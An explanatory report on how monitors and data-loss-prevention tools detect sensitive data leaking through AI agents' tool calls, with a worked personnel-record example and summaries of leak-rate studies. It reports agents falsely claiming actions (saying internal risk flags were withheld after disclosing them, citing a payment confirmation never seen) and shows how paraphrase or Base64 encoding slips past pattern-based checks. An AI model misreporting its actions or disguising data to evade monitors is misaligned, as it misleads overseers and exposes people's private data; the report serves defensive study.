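# Monitoring sensitive data across AI agents' reasoning and tool use

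## What is an agent's trajectory, and when has data leaked from it?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing and calling outside programs, known as tools. Companies and individuals connect agents to email, databases, calendars and document stores, and have them handle tasks such as onboarding a new employee or answering a customer's complaint. These tasks involve both reading private records and writing to people, so data an agent reads at one step can leave the organisation a few steps later. The outgoing text may share few words with the original record, because the model writes something new from what it read. A monitor is any program or model that inspects the agent's work, here for disclosures of sensitive data, and raises an alarm or blocks a step.

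### The agent loop and its record

Agents usually run in a loop. The model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes used this loop, known as ReAct, when they jointly tested agents in 2026 (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

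A tool call is a request to an outside program, with arguments. For an email tool, the arguments are the recipient, subject, body and any attachments. The program returns a result, such as the contents of a file, which the model reads at the next step.

An agent's trajectory is the full ordered record of one run. It includes the instructions the agent received, its reasoning, every tool call with its arguments, every result, whatever the agent wrote to or read from long-term memory, and its messages. In a small example from Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a published file format for such records, a user asks for the current price of Alphabet shares. The next entry contains the agent's reasoning (it needs to look up the current price), a call to a search tool with the arguments "GOOGL" and "price", and the price the tool returned. The last entry contains the agent's answer to the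 user.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and Qin, 2026) expresses the same idea formally. A run is a sequence of steps $\Pi = s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$, and each step $s_i = \langle \text{tool}_i, \text{args}_i, \text{result}_i \rangle$ records the tool, its arguments and what it returned. At step $i$, the model's context consists of all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning. This matters for privacy because once a record is in the context, the model can use it in any later tool call, including calls unrelated to why it fetched the record.

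A monitor can only inspect what someone chose to log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a logging standard still in development, recommends recording how many tokens (chunks of text) went in and out of the model, but makes recording the system instructions and chat history opt-in. There are good reasons to keep private text out of logs, but a team that uses the defaults may know how much text passed through its agent without knowing what the text contained.

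A source is a step where data that should be tracked enters the trajectory. A sink is a step where data can reach someone or something outside, such as sending an email, making a web request or posting publicly. Suppose a manager asks an agent to write a handover note to an outside contractor who will cover for an employee named Dana Reyes. The agent opens Reyes's (fictional) personnel record, which contains a test card number (4111 1111 1111 1111), a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes and a leave of absence from 3 March. Opening the record is the source, and emailing the note to the contractor is the sink. A tool such as a shared chat channel can be a source when the agent reads it and a sink when the agent posts there.

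Security researchers often use "source" in another sense. Cai and colleagues use it for a tool whose result may contain text an attacker controls, because they want to know whether, say, a malicious web page influenced what the agent did later. Tracing an attacker's text is similar to tracing a medical record, but a success rate measured on the first can't be assumed to hold for the second.

Monitors also differ in when they act. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) can block a tool call. Before the call runs, it checks whether policy allows each field to go to that destination for that purpose. NeuroTaint, from Cai and colleagues, audits the log offline instead. Blocking can prevent the disclosure, but the monitor has to decide from the steps so far, and every false alarm interrupts useful work. An offline audit can use the whole run and take longer,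 but by then the contractor has the email, and the audit can only help people work out whom to notify and what to fix.

Either way, a monitor should check the arguments of the call. Baek and colleagues looked for leaked credentials in the email call itself rather than in the agent's account of what it had sent. This was sensible because, in one of their runs, an agent revealed internal risk flags to a customer and then reported that it had withheld them.

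### When a disclosure is a leak

An agent often has to share personal data to do its task. Booking a flight, for example, requires giving the airline the passenger's name. Counting a leak whenever an item on a list of secrets reaches a sink therefore fails for most personal data, though it nearly works for passwords.

This literature usually starts from contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) introduced as a benchmark for privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this benchmark, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes (such as consent, confidentiality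 or a legal requirement). Changing any one of them can make a proper disclosure improper.

Purpose is not on that list, although Nissenbaum says she has become more persuaded by a colleague, Anupam Datta, who wanted to add a parameter for use. For agents, purpose is hard to leave out. Dong and colleagues give the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. Both could go to the same shop. Dong and colleagues accept a disclosure only if it is appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task. Under that rule, data has leaked if it reaches a sink and fails either condition.

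An agent can leak data that it has permission to read. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether the agent may open the personnel file and whether it may send email, but not which values from the file it may put in the body of the email.

Whether sharing Reyes's diagnosis is a leak depends on who receives it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Under its publication *Diabetes in the Workplace and the ADA*, an employer may tell a supervisor about an employee's diabetes to arrange an accommodation, and may tell first-aid staff in case she needs emergency treatment. It may not tell her co-workers, even when they ask why she gets extra breaks. Even telling them that she has an accommodation discloses a disability. A contractor who is only picking up her work fits none of the exceptions. The sentence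 "Dana has type 1 diabetes" can therefore be proper in a message to the first-aid officer and a leak in the handover note, and a monitor cannot distinguish the two cases without checking the recipient.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) presents a method in which the system reasons about who will receive information and what they could infer from it. The method cut privacy failures per step by 53 to 80 per cent, but it also reduced usefulness by an amount that varied with the model. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often disagreed about what counts as a privacy violation. In borderline cases, therefore, researchers scoring a monitor rely on somebody's judgement about which leaks are real.

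Baek and colleagues sort agents' mistakes into five types. Most of the examples here are adapted from their test scenarios.

- Data awareness: the agent mishandles data that is sensitive wherever it goes, as when it copies a departing employee's password into a new hire's welcome email.
- Audience awareness: the agent exposes information to the wrong people, as when a meeting recap reveals to a partner company that its client may sue it.
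- Policy compliance: the agent breaks an explicit rule, as when it gives a pushy customer the supplier's price for a laptop against company procedure.
- Data minimisation: the agent retrieves, carries forward or exposes more than the task requires, as when it puts a passport number in a shared calendar entry for a flight.
- Access-boundary awareness: the agent goes into systems or records outside the task, as when it opens the payroll folder in order to schedule a meeting.

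The types of failure overlap. Including Reyes's diagnosis in the contractor's note is a failure of audience awareness and data minimisation, and also of policy compliance if her employer has written the rule down. Some failures don't involve a sink. An agent that reads the payroll folder and sends nothing has overstepped without leaking, but it now holds more data that it could leak.

All of this can happen without an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (2026) concerns cooperative agents that leak data by including more than the task's context warrants. In the Singapore–Korea evaluation, no agent handled every ordinary task both correctly and safely. An attacker can cause the same failures through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

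### Five forms of one record

The contractor needs to know when Reyes will be away and which jobs to take over. A correct note might read: "Dana is away from 3 March. Please take over the supplier invoices." That note uses the personnel record but leaks nothing. The table lists five other ways the record could leave.

| Form | What the note contains | Card number | Illness | Leave date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
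| Copied row | "Dana Reyes, 4111 1111 1111 1111, type 1 diabetes, leave from 3 March" | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Paraphrase | "Dana's body makes no insulin, and she will be off from the third of March" | No | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Summary | "Dana starts medical leave in early March" | No | Only that the reason is medical | Approximate |
| Inference | "Dana is away from 3 March. Before then, please plan calls around her blood-sugar checks and injections" | No | The reader can work out diabetes | Disclosed |
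| Another encoding | Each field of the row in Base64, so that "type 1 diabetes" becomes `dHlwZSAxIGRpYWJldGVz` | Disclosed on decoding | Disclosed on decoding | Disclosed on decoding |

The leave date appears in all five, exactly or roughly, and the contractor is entitled to know it. A monitor that flagged anything traceable to the personnel record would therefore flag the correct note too.

The paraphrase reveals the whole diagnosis without using either of its words, because type 1 is the form of diabetes in which the body makes no insulin. This paraphrase omits the card number, but another could spell it out as a four followed by fifteen ones. The summary is vaguer, but "medical leave" still reveals too much to the contractor by the EEOC's standard, which bars an employer from explaining an absence to other employees when the absence relates to a disability.

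The inference is awkward for a different reason, which is that each phrase in it could pass for ordinary scheduling advice. The EEOC lists breaks to test blood sugar and a private place for insulin injections among the accommodations for diabetes, so an attentive reader will guess the illness, though not necessarily the type. Nissenbaum retells an older example, in which a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder, and a party guest later remarks that he was the first person to confess to that priest. The two remarks together identify the murderer, though neither does alone. European law already takes account of such deductions. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name can amount to processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation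 from it.

Base64 rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. It needs no key, and anyone who recognises it can reverse it in seconds, so the encoded row discloses as much as the copied row to a recipient who decodes it. An agent would have little honest reason to encode a line of a handover note, but email software routinely encodes attachments this way, so the presence of Base64 alone does not prove concealment.

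### Counting a monitor's errors

Three rates describe how well a monitor performs. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real leaks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real leaks.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios and reported a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. In half of the scenarios, material from a source reached or influenced a sink. These figures imply the counts below. Under their definition of a source, a positive case means that an attacker's content reached or influenced a sink, but the arithmetic is the same for leaks.

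| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 187 | 13 | 200 |
| Harmless cases | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The detection rate is 187 out of 200, or 93.5 per cent. The false positive rate is 16 out of 200, or 8 per cent. Precision is 187 out of 203 alarms, or about 92 per cent.

Evaluators must choose what counts as one case. Cai and colleagues score each scenario once, whereas *PrivacyFlow* counts failures at each step. A monitor that notices one of three leaks in a run gets full marks when scored by run, but one in three when scored by leak.

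Unlike the detection and false positive rates, precision also depends on how common leaks are. Half the scenarios in this test were positive, a far higher leak rate than an office would tolerate. If 100 runs in 10,000 leaked, a monitor with the same two rates would catch about 94 of the leaks and raise 792 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

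## How does data loss prevention recognise sensitive data, and what does rewriting do to it?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in storage, in use or in transit, and blocks or reports disclosures that break a policy. Companies used it on email and file transfers long before they had AI agents, so it is often the first monitor to check an agent's outgoing messages. Where leaks are rare, a monitor is only usable if it seldom flags harmless messages. DLP tries to avoid such false alarms by testing for specific things, such as a valid card number or a label on a file. Most of the examples below come from Microsoft Purview, which provides DLP for Microsoft 365 and its AI assistant, Copilot.

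### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method uses a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes text, such as "sixteen digits, optionally with a space after every fourth". Microsoft's detectors of this kind, called sensitive information types, match either regular expressions or keywords. The software stores only the pattern and the word list, so it doesn't need a copy of anyone's record.

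Plenty of harmless numbers have sixteen digits, so a card-number detector usually adds a checksum. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add up all the digits. A valid number gives a multiple of 10. In Dana Reyes's card number, 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubling applies to the 4 and to seven of the 1s, and the other eight 1s stay as they are:

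$$(4 \times 2) + (7 \times 1 \times 2) + (8 \times 1) = 8 + 14 + 8 = 30$$

The number passes. If someone mistyped the last digit as a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. The check catches every single-digit error, but about one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers also passes, including some order numbers.

DLP rules therefore look for supporting evidence. Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* explains that keywords raise the confidence of a match from low to medium to high. An administrator might block an email on a high-confidence match and only warn the sender on a weaker one. The copied row in the Reyes example has no word such as "card" or "expiry", so a rule that blocks only high-confidence matches could let the number through with a warning.

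To detect the diagnosis, the company would need a keyword list. A list containing "diabetes" would flag the copied row. Adding "insulin" and "blood sugar" would also catch the paraphrase and the inference, but someone would have to think of every way to describe every illness. The longer list would also flag the staff newsletter's article on healthy eating.

### Exact matching against hashed records

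Exact data matching looks for the company's own records rather than a general pattern. The company supplies a table of real values, which, as Microsoft describes it, are hashed with a salt so that only the hashes reach the service. A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string. The same text always gives the same string, but recovering the text from the string is impractical. The salt is an extra value added before hashing, which makes it harder to recover the records by hashing likely guesses.

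When a message goes out, the software hashes the candidate values in it and looks them up in the table. A rule names a primary element, such as the card number, and supporting elements, such as the surname, that should appear within a set number of characters of it. Reyes's card number next to "Reyes" is almost certainly her record. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* recommends the method to reduce false positives, because it flags only data that matches an entry in the table. An email containing the contractor's own card number would trigger the pattern detector but not the exact match.

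The method can also miss altered values, because changing even one character produces an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "T1D" doesn't match the hash of "type 1 diabetes". Software can remove small differences before hashing, such as the spaces in a card number, but it can't do the same for a diagnosis that someone has reworded.

### Fingerprinting

A company can also use document fingerprinting to recognise a page of a contract after someone has cut or edited it. The software usually splits the text into short overlapping sequences, called n-grams, then hashes each one and stores the hashes. It splits and hashes each outgoing message in the same way and counts the hashes that match. Shu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, judged that the commercial products of the time probably all worked like this.

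One way to measure a text's similarity to the record is to count how many of the record's three-word sequences it contains, treating each group of four digits as a word. The copied row has thirteen words and so gives eleven sequences, from "Dana Reyes 4111" to "from 3 March". The paraphrase and the summary contain none of them. The inference, which gives away the diagnosis, and the correct handover note, which leaks nothing, each contain one, "from 3 March", so both are 9 per cent similar to the record.

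Microsoft offers fingerprinting mainly for forms. A company uploads a blank template, such as a patent application, and Microsoft stores a hash of its word pattern instead of the document. For an exact match, a scanned document must contain all the text of the original form. An administrator can also allow partial matches. In Microsoft's example, a 50 per cent match counts as low confidence, 70 per cent as medium and 90 per cent as high. Microsoft advises raising the threshold after too many false alarms and lowering it after too many misses. Adjusting the threshold helps when an agent attaches the completed personnel form with a few lines missing, but no threshold can separate the inference from the correct note.

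### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. It sits in the item's metadata, and a DLP rule is triggered by the label without examining the text. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes how the software enforces this for Copilot by retrieving the file's label and acting on it. Such rules miss items that people forget to label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, points out that they have nothing to match in an unlabelled library.

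In the Reyes example, a rule could check for a label when the agent opens the personnel file or when it sends the email. If the HR department labelled the file, a rule could keep the agent from using it at all. This would prevent all five leaks, but it would also prevent the correct note, because the leave date is in the same file. If the agent may read the file, the new email it writes would have no label, and a rule on outgoing mail would not catch it, unless another system copied the label over.

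### Trained classifiers

Microsoft's guide suggests trained classifiers for "complex content" that isn't suited to patterns or exact matches. Training one generally means collecting examples of, say, medical reports and other documents, then adjusting a statistical model until it separates the two. The software stores the model's parameters, and the classifier flags a document when its score passes a threshold.

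A classifier might learn that "insulin" and "injections" tend to occur in medical text without anyone listing them, so it has some chance of recognising the paraphrase. But companies usually train classifiers on whole documents, and the handover note is only a line or two, mostly about scheduling. Whether the classifier flags such a note depends on its training examples. Some auditors use a related technique, which compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

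### The methods applied to six notes

The table applies each method to the correct note and to the five that leak. It assumes a pattern rule for card numbers and the word "diabetes", an exact match on the card number with the surname as supporting evidence, and a fingerprint of the row with a 50 per cent threshold. The personnel file has a label, and the new email doesn't. The entries in the last column are guesses about how a typical classifier for medical text would behave, while the other columns follow from how the methods work.

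| Note | Pattern or keyword | Exact match | Fingerprint | Label | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct note | No | No | No (1 of 11) | No | Unlikely to fire |
| Copied row | Fires | Fires | Fires (11 of 11) | No | Probably fires |
| Paraphrase | No | No | No (0 of 11) | No | May fire |
| Summary | No | No | No (0 of 11) | No | May fire |
| Inference | No | No | No (1 of 11) | No | May fire |
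| Base64 | No | No | No (0 of 11) | No | Unlikely to fire |

Patterns, exact matches and fingerprints compare characters, and the label rule reads metadata. The contractor learns about the illness from the meaning of the sentence, which none of these methods measures. The encoded row goes undetected because Base64 turns the card number into `NDExMSAxMTExIDExMTEgMTExMQ==`, which contains no digits. Software that decoded the text before testing it would find every match that was found in the copied row.

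Even the keyword rule that catches the copied row would flag a legitimate message to the first-aid officer. An administrator can exempt particular recipients, but someone has to foresee which exemptions will be needed.

### What DLP is good at

DLP works well for copied identifiers, and agents do copy them. Baek and colleagues describe a case where a departing employee's password ends up in a new hire's welcome email, a mistake that exact matching is well suited to catch. A thief needs all sixteen digits of a card number, so a useful leak must include them in some recoverable form. A message can reveal an illness, however, without preserving any particular wording.

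Regular expressions and hash lookups also take very little computing and give the same result every time, and an administrator can see exactly which characters triggered a match. Prompt injection can't change how a regular expression matches a card number, so an attacker would have to make the agent rewrite or encode the number first. These tests are a sensible first check for a company mainly worried about an agent pasting credentials into emails, and the software can run them before an email leaves.

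### Leaks that software has altered

Security researchers knew before AI agents arrived that leaked text often differs from the original. In one case, Shu and colleagues studied a confidential email posted through WordPress, which replaces every space with a plus sign when it submits the text. A reader barely notices the change, but every fingerprint sequence that contained a space no longer matches the original.

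They identified two weaknesses in ordinary fingerprinting. First, it ignores the order in which sequences appear, so if the secret is "abcdefg", a harmless text with "efg", "cde" and "abc" scattered through it matches three of the secret's five three-letter sequences. Second, longer sequences make such coincidences rarer, but a small edit breaks them more easily. The standard length was eight bytes (roughly eight characters).

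Their own system, AlignDLD, used three-byte sequences and kept track of their order. It used alignment, a method from computational biology that lines up two strings, rewards matches and penalises mismatches and gaps. The best-scoring stretch shows how much of the secret the message contains. To save time, the system compared a sample of about 12 per cent of the sequences. It chose each sequence by comparing it with its neighbours, so that a secret pasted into the middle of a long message would still yield much the same sample.

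Shu and colleagues treated 50 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron as secrets and 950 others as harmless. After WordPress altered the secrets, AlignDLD detected all of them, while the fingerprinting baseline detected 63.8 per cent. AlignDLD also had a lower false alarm rate, at 0.8 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent for the baseline. Going by the chart's labels, these rates are shares of the harmless emails, but the paper's formula divides by the number of alarms.

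A harder test replaced one byte in every eight with a random one. At one threshold, AlignDLD caught more than 80 per cent of the leaks, while the baseline caught none. The sequence lengths explain much of the difference. If the changes are evenly spaced, every eight-byte sequence contains a changed byte, so no fingerprint matches, but five out of every eight three-byte sequences stay intact. AlignDLD also detected truncated text, finding fragments as short as 32 bytes from a text of about a thousand, provided the threshold wasn't too high.

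Moving passages around reduced the system's accuracy. Shu and colleagues designed it for accidental leaks, so they left strong encryption and insiders who deliberately hide data out of scope.

AlignDLD best tolerated edits that left most of the surviving characters in their original order, which a language model's paraphrase doesn't do. The paraphrase shares little with Reyes's record beyond the words "Dana", "from" and "March". The correct note shares those three words and the figure 3 with the record, so an alignment score would probably rank it as the closer copy. AlignDLD made it much harder to disguise copying by accident, but it doesn't extend to text that an agent has composed afresh.

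### What DLP for AI assistants inspects

Current DLP for assistants mostly applies the same recognition methods in new places. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP for Copilot checks the text that a user types into a prompt for sensitive information types. If it finds any, Copilot either refuses to respond or responds without searching the web, depending on the rule. DLP also checks the sensitivity labels of stored files and emails. Copilot leaves the content of a blocked item out of its response but can still cite the item.

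Microsoft illustrates the prompt check with the example of a confidential merger. An administrator adds the project's code name as a custom type, and Copilot then blocks any prompt that contains it. This is a reasonable precaution against casual questions, but a user who asks about "the takeover we're planning" would get past the rule because the prompt doesn't contain the code name.

Checking the typed prompt often misses the sensitive data an agent handles. A manager who asks for a handover note types nothing sensitive, and Reyes's card number and diagnosis enter the trajectory later, in a tool result. The documentation also warns that DLP doesn't scan files that users upload into a prompt. This was still true in December 2026, according to a specialist's blog post, *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026). Microsoft has announced attachment scanning,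 as well as DLP for agents that run on an employee's own computer. Most of its new features are due to enter preview in January 2027.

Another planned control would rely less on people remembering to label files and emails. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that the control would keep files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI assistants, if Purview had already classified them as sensitive, even without a label. The estimated date is again January 2027. Like a label on Reyes's file, the control would still work at the source, so excluding the file would also exclude the leave date.

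Developers who build their own agents can place the checks closer to the output. Microsoft offers a software kit that checks an agent's prompts and responses against DLP policies in real time and can block either. Microsoft (2026) also announced prompt checks for agents built on Foundry, its development platform, from the middle of the year. Checking responses is more useful here than checking prompts, because responses can contain text the agent has written. A DLP policy that relies on patterns will still miss paraphrased data in those responses.

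Microsoft's DLP offers less coverage for assistants from other companies. On Windows computers that a company has enrolled, it can warn or block users who share sensitive information with outside AI sites through a browser. Purview also has connectors for ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude, but calebamcdowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* explains that these collect conversations on a schedule after they have taken place and can't stop anything. Inside Microsoft 365, by contrast, a policy can act before the mail server sends an email. If Reyes's employer used such a policy, it would check the handover note before the email went to the contractor, with roughly the results in the table.

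### The Copilot incident of January and February 2026

DLP can also fail when nobody has rewritten anything. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails with a confidential label, although their organisations had DLP policies to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the problem as CW1226324. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, it blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders; inboxes were unaffected.

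The emails were labelled correctly, so the system didn't need to match patterns in their text. The code that should have enforced the labels was faulty, and a better classifier wouldn't have helped. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon Web Services, told The Stack that in such a system a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test on a repaired account, using a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot said it could find a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. TechInformed reports that the fix had reached most of the affected environments by 20 February. The public incident notices don't give the number of organisations or emails involved.

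A Microsoft spokesperson said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Windows Report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). Users had written the emails themselves, and Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking. Microsoft conceded that Copilot should have excluded them. If this account is right, labelled data entered the model's context against policy, but the bug itself sent nothing to an outsider. If the label check at the source failed in the same way for an agent with an email tool, only the check on outgoing text would remain, and a summary of a confidential email can easily pass that check.

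## How often do agents leak during ordinary work, and at which steps?

DLP catches copied identifiers but misses most rewritten text, so its value depends on what agents do with private records. Several research groups have measured this by giving agents routine tasks, placing sensitive data among the records, and checking where it ended up. The leak rates they found range from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, partly because they tested different agents and counted different things.

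### Twelve office tasks

The Singapore–Korea evaluation comes closest to ordinary office work. Baek and colleagues wrote twelve multi-step tasks, six at each institute, such as onboarding a new employee, booking a flight and writing public help articles from support tickets. No task involved an attacker, although one simulated customer was pushy. The agents searched unfiltered files, databases and chat channels that mixed useful facts with passwords, health details and internal notes.

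Both institutes ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of the same three models, for a total of 720 runs. Baek and colleagues identify the models only as A and B, which are closed, and C, which has open weights. Each institute built its own software for running the agents, to see whether differences in software affected the findings. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments on more than 95 per cent of the criteria they checked.

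The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion, for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks | Run by | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | Singapore | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's six | Korea | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | Singapore | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea's six | Korea | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

In the pooled results, 189 of 703 runs (27 per cent) were fully correct and fully safe. Singapore left out 17 runs that hit a step limit. The measure is strict because an agent can fail it without leaking anything, for example by forgetting to attach the staff handbook.

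The safety criteria alone are more informative about leaks. Agents broke at least one of them in 287 of the 678 runs that could be scored for safety, or 42 per cent. The figure was 21 per cent for Model B, 51 per cent for Model A and 55 per cent for Model C. The models met between 80 and 100 per cent of the individual safety criteria in every row of the table, but breaking a single criterion counts as a breach for the whole run. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of six criteria would complete only about 53 per cent of its runs without a breach.

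Every task contained something to leak, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in an average office. They can also make a weak agent look safer than it is, because it may never reach the risky step. When Korea ran its own tasks, 19.1 per cent of Model C's safety criteria didn't apply for this reason. In one run, an agent was supposed to summarise a set of software issues and redact the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge counted this as safe handling, while the human reviewer thought the run hadn't tested whether the agent could redact secrets.

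The set-up also affected the results. Model B's score on Singapore's tasks fell from 58.3 per cent to 35.0 per cent when Korea ran them. Its safety hardly changed, so the drop came from ordinary mistakes in the work.

### Tasks done correctly but not safely

In some tasks, agents did nearly everything the user asked and still almost always broke a safety rule. One of Korea's tasks was to look up software vulnerabilities, file issues about them and write a summary report. Outsiders could read both the issues and the report. In Korea's runs, the models met at least 97 per cent of the correctness criteria, but only 10 per cent of runs were fully safe. Another task was to copy configuration files from a private code repository into a public template. Models A and B made no mistakes in the copying itself, but at most 10 per cent of any model's runs were fully safe.

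In one of Singapore's tasks, a customer asked why his laptop was late and demanded the supplier's name and price, which the agent was not allowed to give him. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but were never fully safe. Model B met every safety criterion and scored only 3.3 percentage points lower on correctness, so the task didn't force a choice between helping the customer and protecting the supplier's details.

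Baek and colleagues found that agents usually recognised obvious secrets such as passwords and API keys. They did worse when a user pressed them or when the right answer depended on the audience, such as when an agent put a customer's access token in an email to a colleague. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the results of the configuration task, where most of the sensitive material was tokens and keys. Perhaps the agents removed the keys and left in less obvious items, such as internal server addresses.

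### The refund run

An agent for a fictional shop revealed internal risk flags to a customer, even though it knew the rule against doing so. The customer wanted a refund for a faulty headset. After verifying her email and billing address, the agent opened her profile, which listed her risk level as "critical" and her watchlist status as "flagged", and included notes about her past refunds. The shop's policy required a supervisor to review such cases and allowed the agent to tell the customer only that her case needed a specialised review.

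In its reasoning, the agent stated this correctly, including that it should not share the notes or flags. It then asked the customer for the supervisor's email address. She replied that she was the customer and didn't have a supervisor. The agent apologised, correctly told her that her case needed review, and asked again for the address, which she didn't know.

The agent's next message began with a suitable reply about the review, but further down it became something like an escalation memo. It listed the customer's risk level, her watchlist status, the concerns about her past refunds and the policy that disqualified her. The agent then recorded that it had informed the customer without revealing the internal flags.

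The agent may have drafted a memo for the supervisor, had no address to send it to, and put it in the only conversation it had open. The message to the customer contained the database's field names word for word, so a simple keyword rule on outgoing messages could have caught it.

Other agents also made false claims about actions. In the flight-booking task, one agent said it could see a payment confirmation that never appeared in its browser. It then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed.

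### Sharing more of everything

An agent that shares little will rarely leak, but it may not be much use. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured both leakage and usefulness in conversations between two agents. The study used ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal attributes in areas such as health, housing and money. One agent, the sender, acted for one of these people in situations such as negotiating with a landlord, and the other agent played the landlord. Pairing the people across 49 situations gave 4,410 conversations to simulate.

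For each situation, a labelling model marked which attributes were appropriate to share. Sharma and colleagues then calculated completeness, the fraction of necessary attributes that the sender disclosed, and leakage, the fraction of inappropriate attributes that it disclosed. They tested seven open-weight sender models from the Qwen and Llama families.

Models that scored higher on completeness also leaked more, and none combined high completeness with low leakage. Qwen3 4B Instruct disclosed 45.6 per cent of the necessary attributes and 4.7 per cent of the inappropriate ones, compared with 24.5 per cent and 0.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

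Models that reasoned before answering completed more of the task than their non-reasoning counterparts, but also leaked slightly more. For Qwen3 8B, the leakage rate was 2.2 per cent with reasoning and 1.8 per cent without. Conversation length made a bigger difference, with leakage up to three times as high after six turns as after one.

Sharma and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the link between capability and leakage is a structural feature of current agents. Completeness here means how much the agent disclosed, so a talkative model will tend to score higher on both completeness and leakage, even if it is no more capable in other ways. The seven models were also fairly small, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Singapore's runs of the office tasks, Model B was both the most correct and the safest overall, so correctness and safety don't always trade off.

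### Tool arguments

When an agent fetches one fact from a file, the tool often returns the whole file. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a real agent application. A user asked the agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returned the full transaction record, and the agent also sent the auditor the card number and security code.

Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure and define it with sets. $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, $D_{trans}$ is what it passed to the outside tool, $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is what the outside tool needs to do its job. The over-exposed data is

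$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{OE}$ is the data the agent retrieved and sent that the user didn't intend to send and the tool didn't need. If the agent writing Dana Reyes's handover note sends her leave date and diagnosis to the contractor, $D_{OE}$ contains only the diagnosis.

AgentRaft searches for such cases automatically. It maps which tools can pass data to which others, then writes a user request to trigger each chain, such as reading a file and then sending an email. It runs the request and records what data passes along the chain. Several language models, guided by European, Californian and Chinese privacy law, then vote on whether the task required each piece of data.

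AgentRaft found that agents over-exposed data in 57.07 per cent of the possible tool chains in a test environment based on 6,675 real tools. Of the data fields the agents transmitted, 65.42 per cent were unnecessary. These figures cover all the chains that can leak, including some that people may rarely or never use. AgentRaft uncovered nearly all the leaking chains with about 150 requests, while random testing found fewer than a fifth after 300.

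*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also found frequent leaks at this step. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents put sensitive data that the task didn't need into tool arguments in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. In most of the tasks, sensitive data appeared in the tool arguments or the logs but not in the answer to the user. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, which has 180 scenarios about leaks through a single agent's tool calls.

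Only some tool calls are sinks. An email to an auditor leaves the company, but a query to the company's own database stays inside it. A monitor can usually distinguish them by the tool's name and, for an email, the recipient's address.

### Messages between agents

Some companies split a job between several agents. One agent might read Reyes's personnel record and ask another to write the handover note. If the first agent forwards the whole record, the second also receives her diagnosis, and so does any system that stores their messages.

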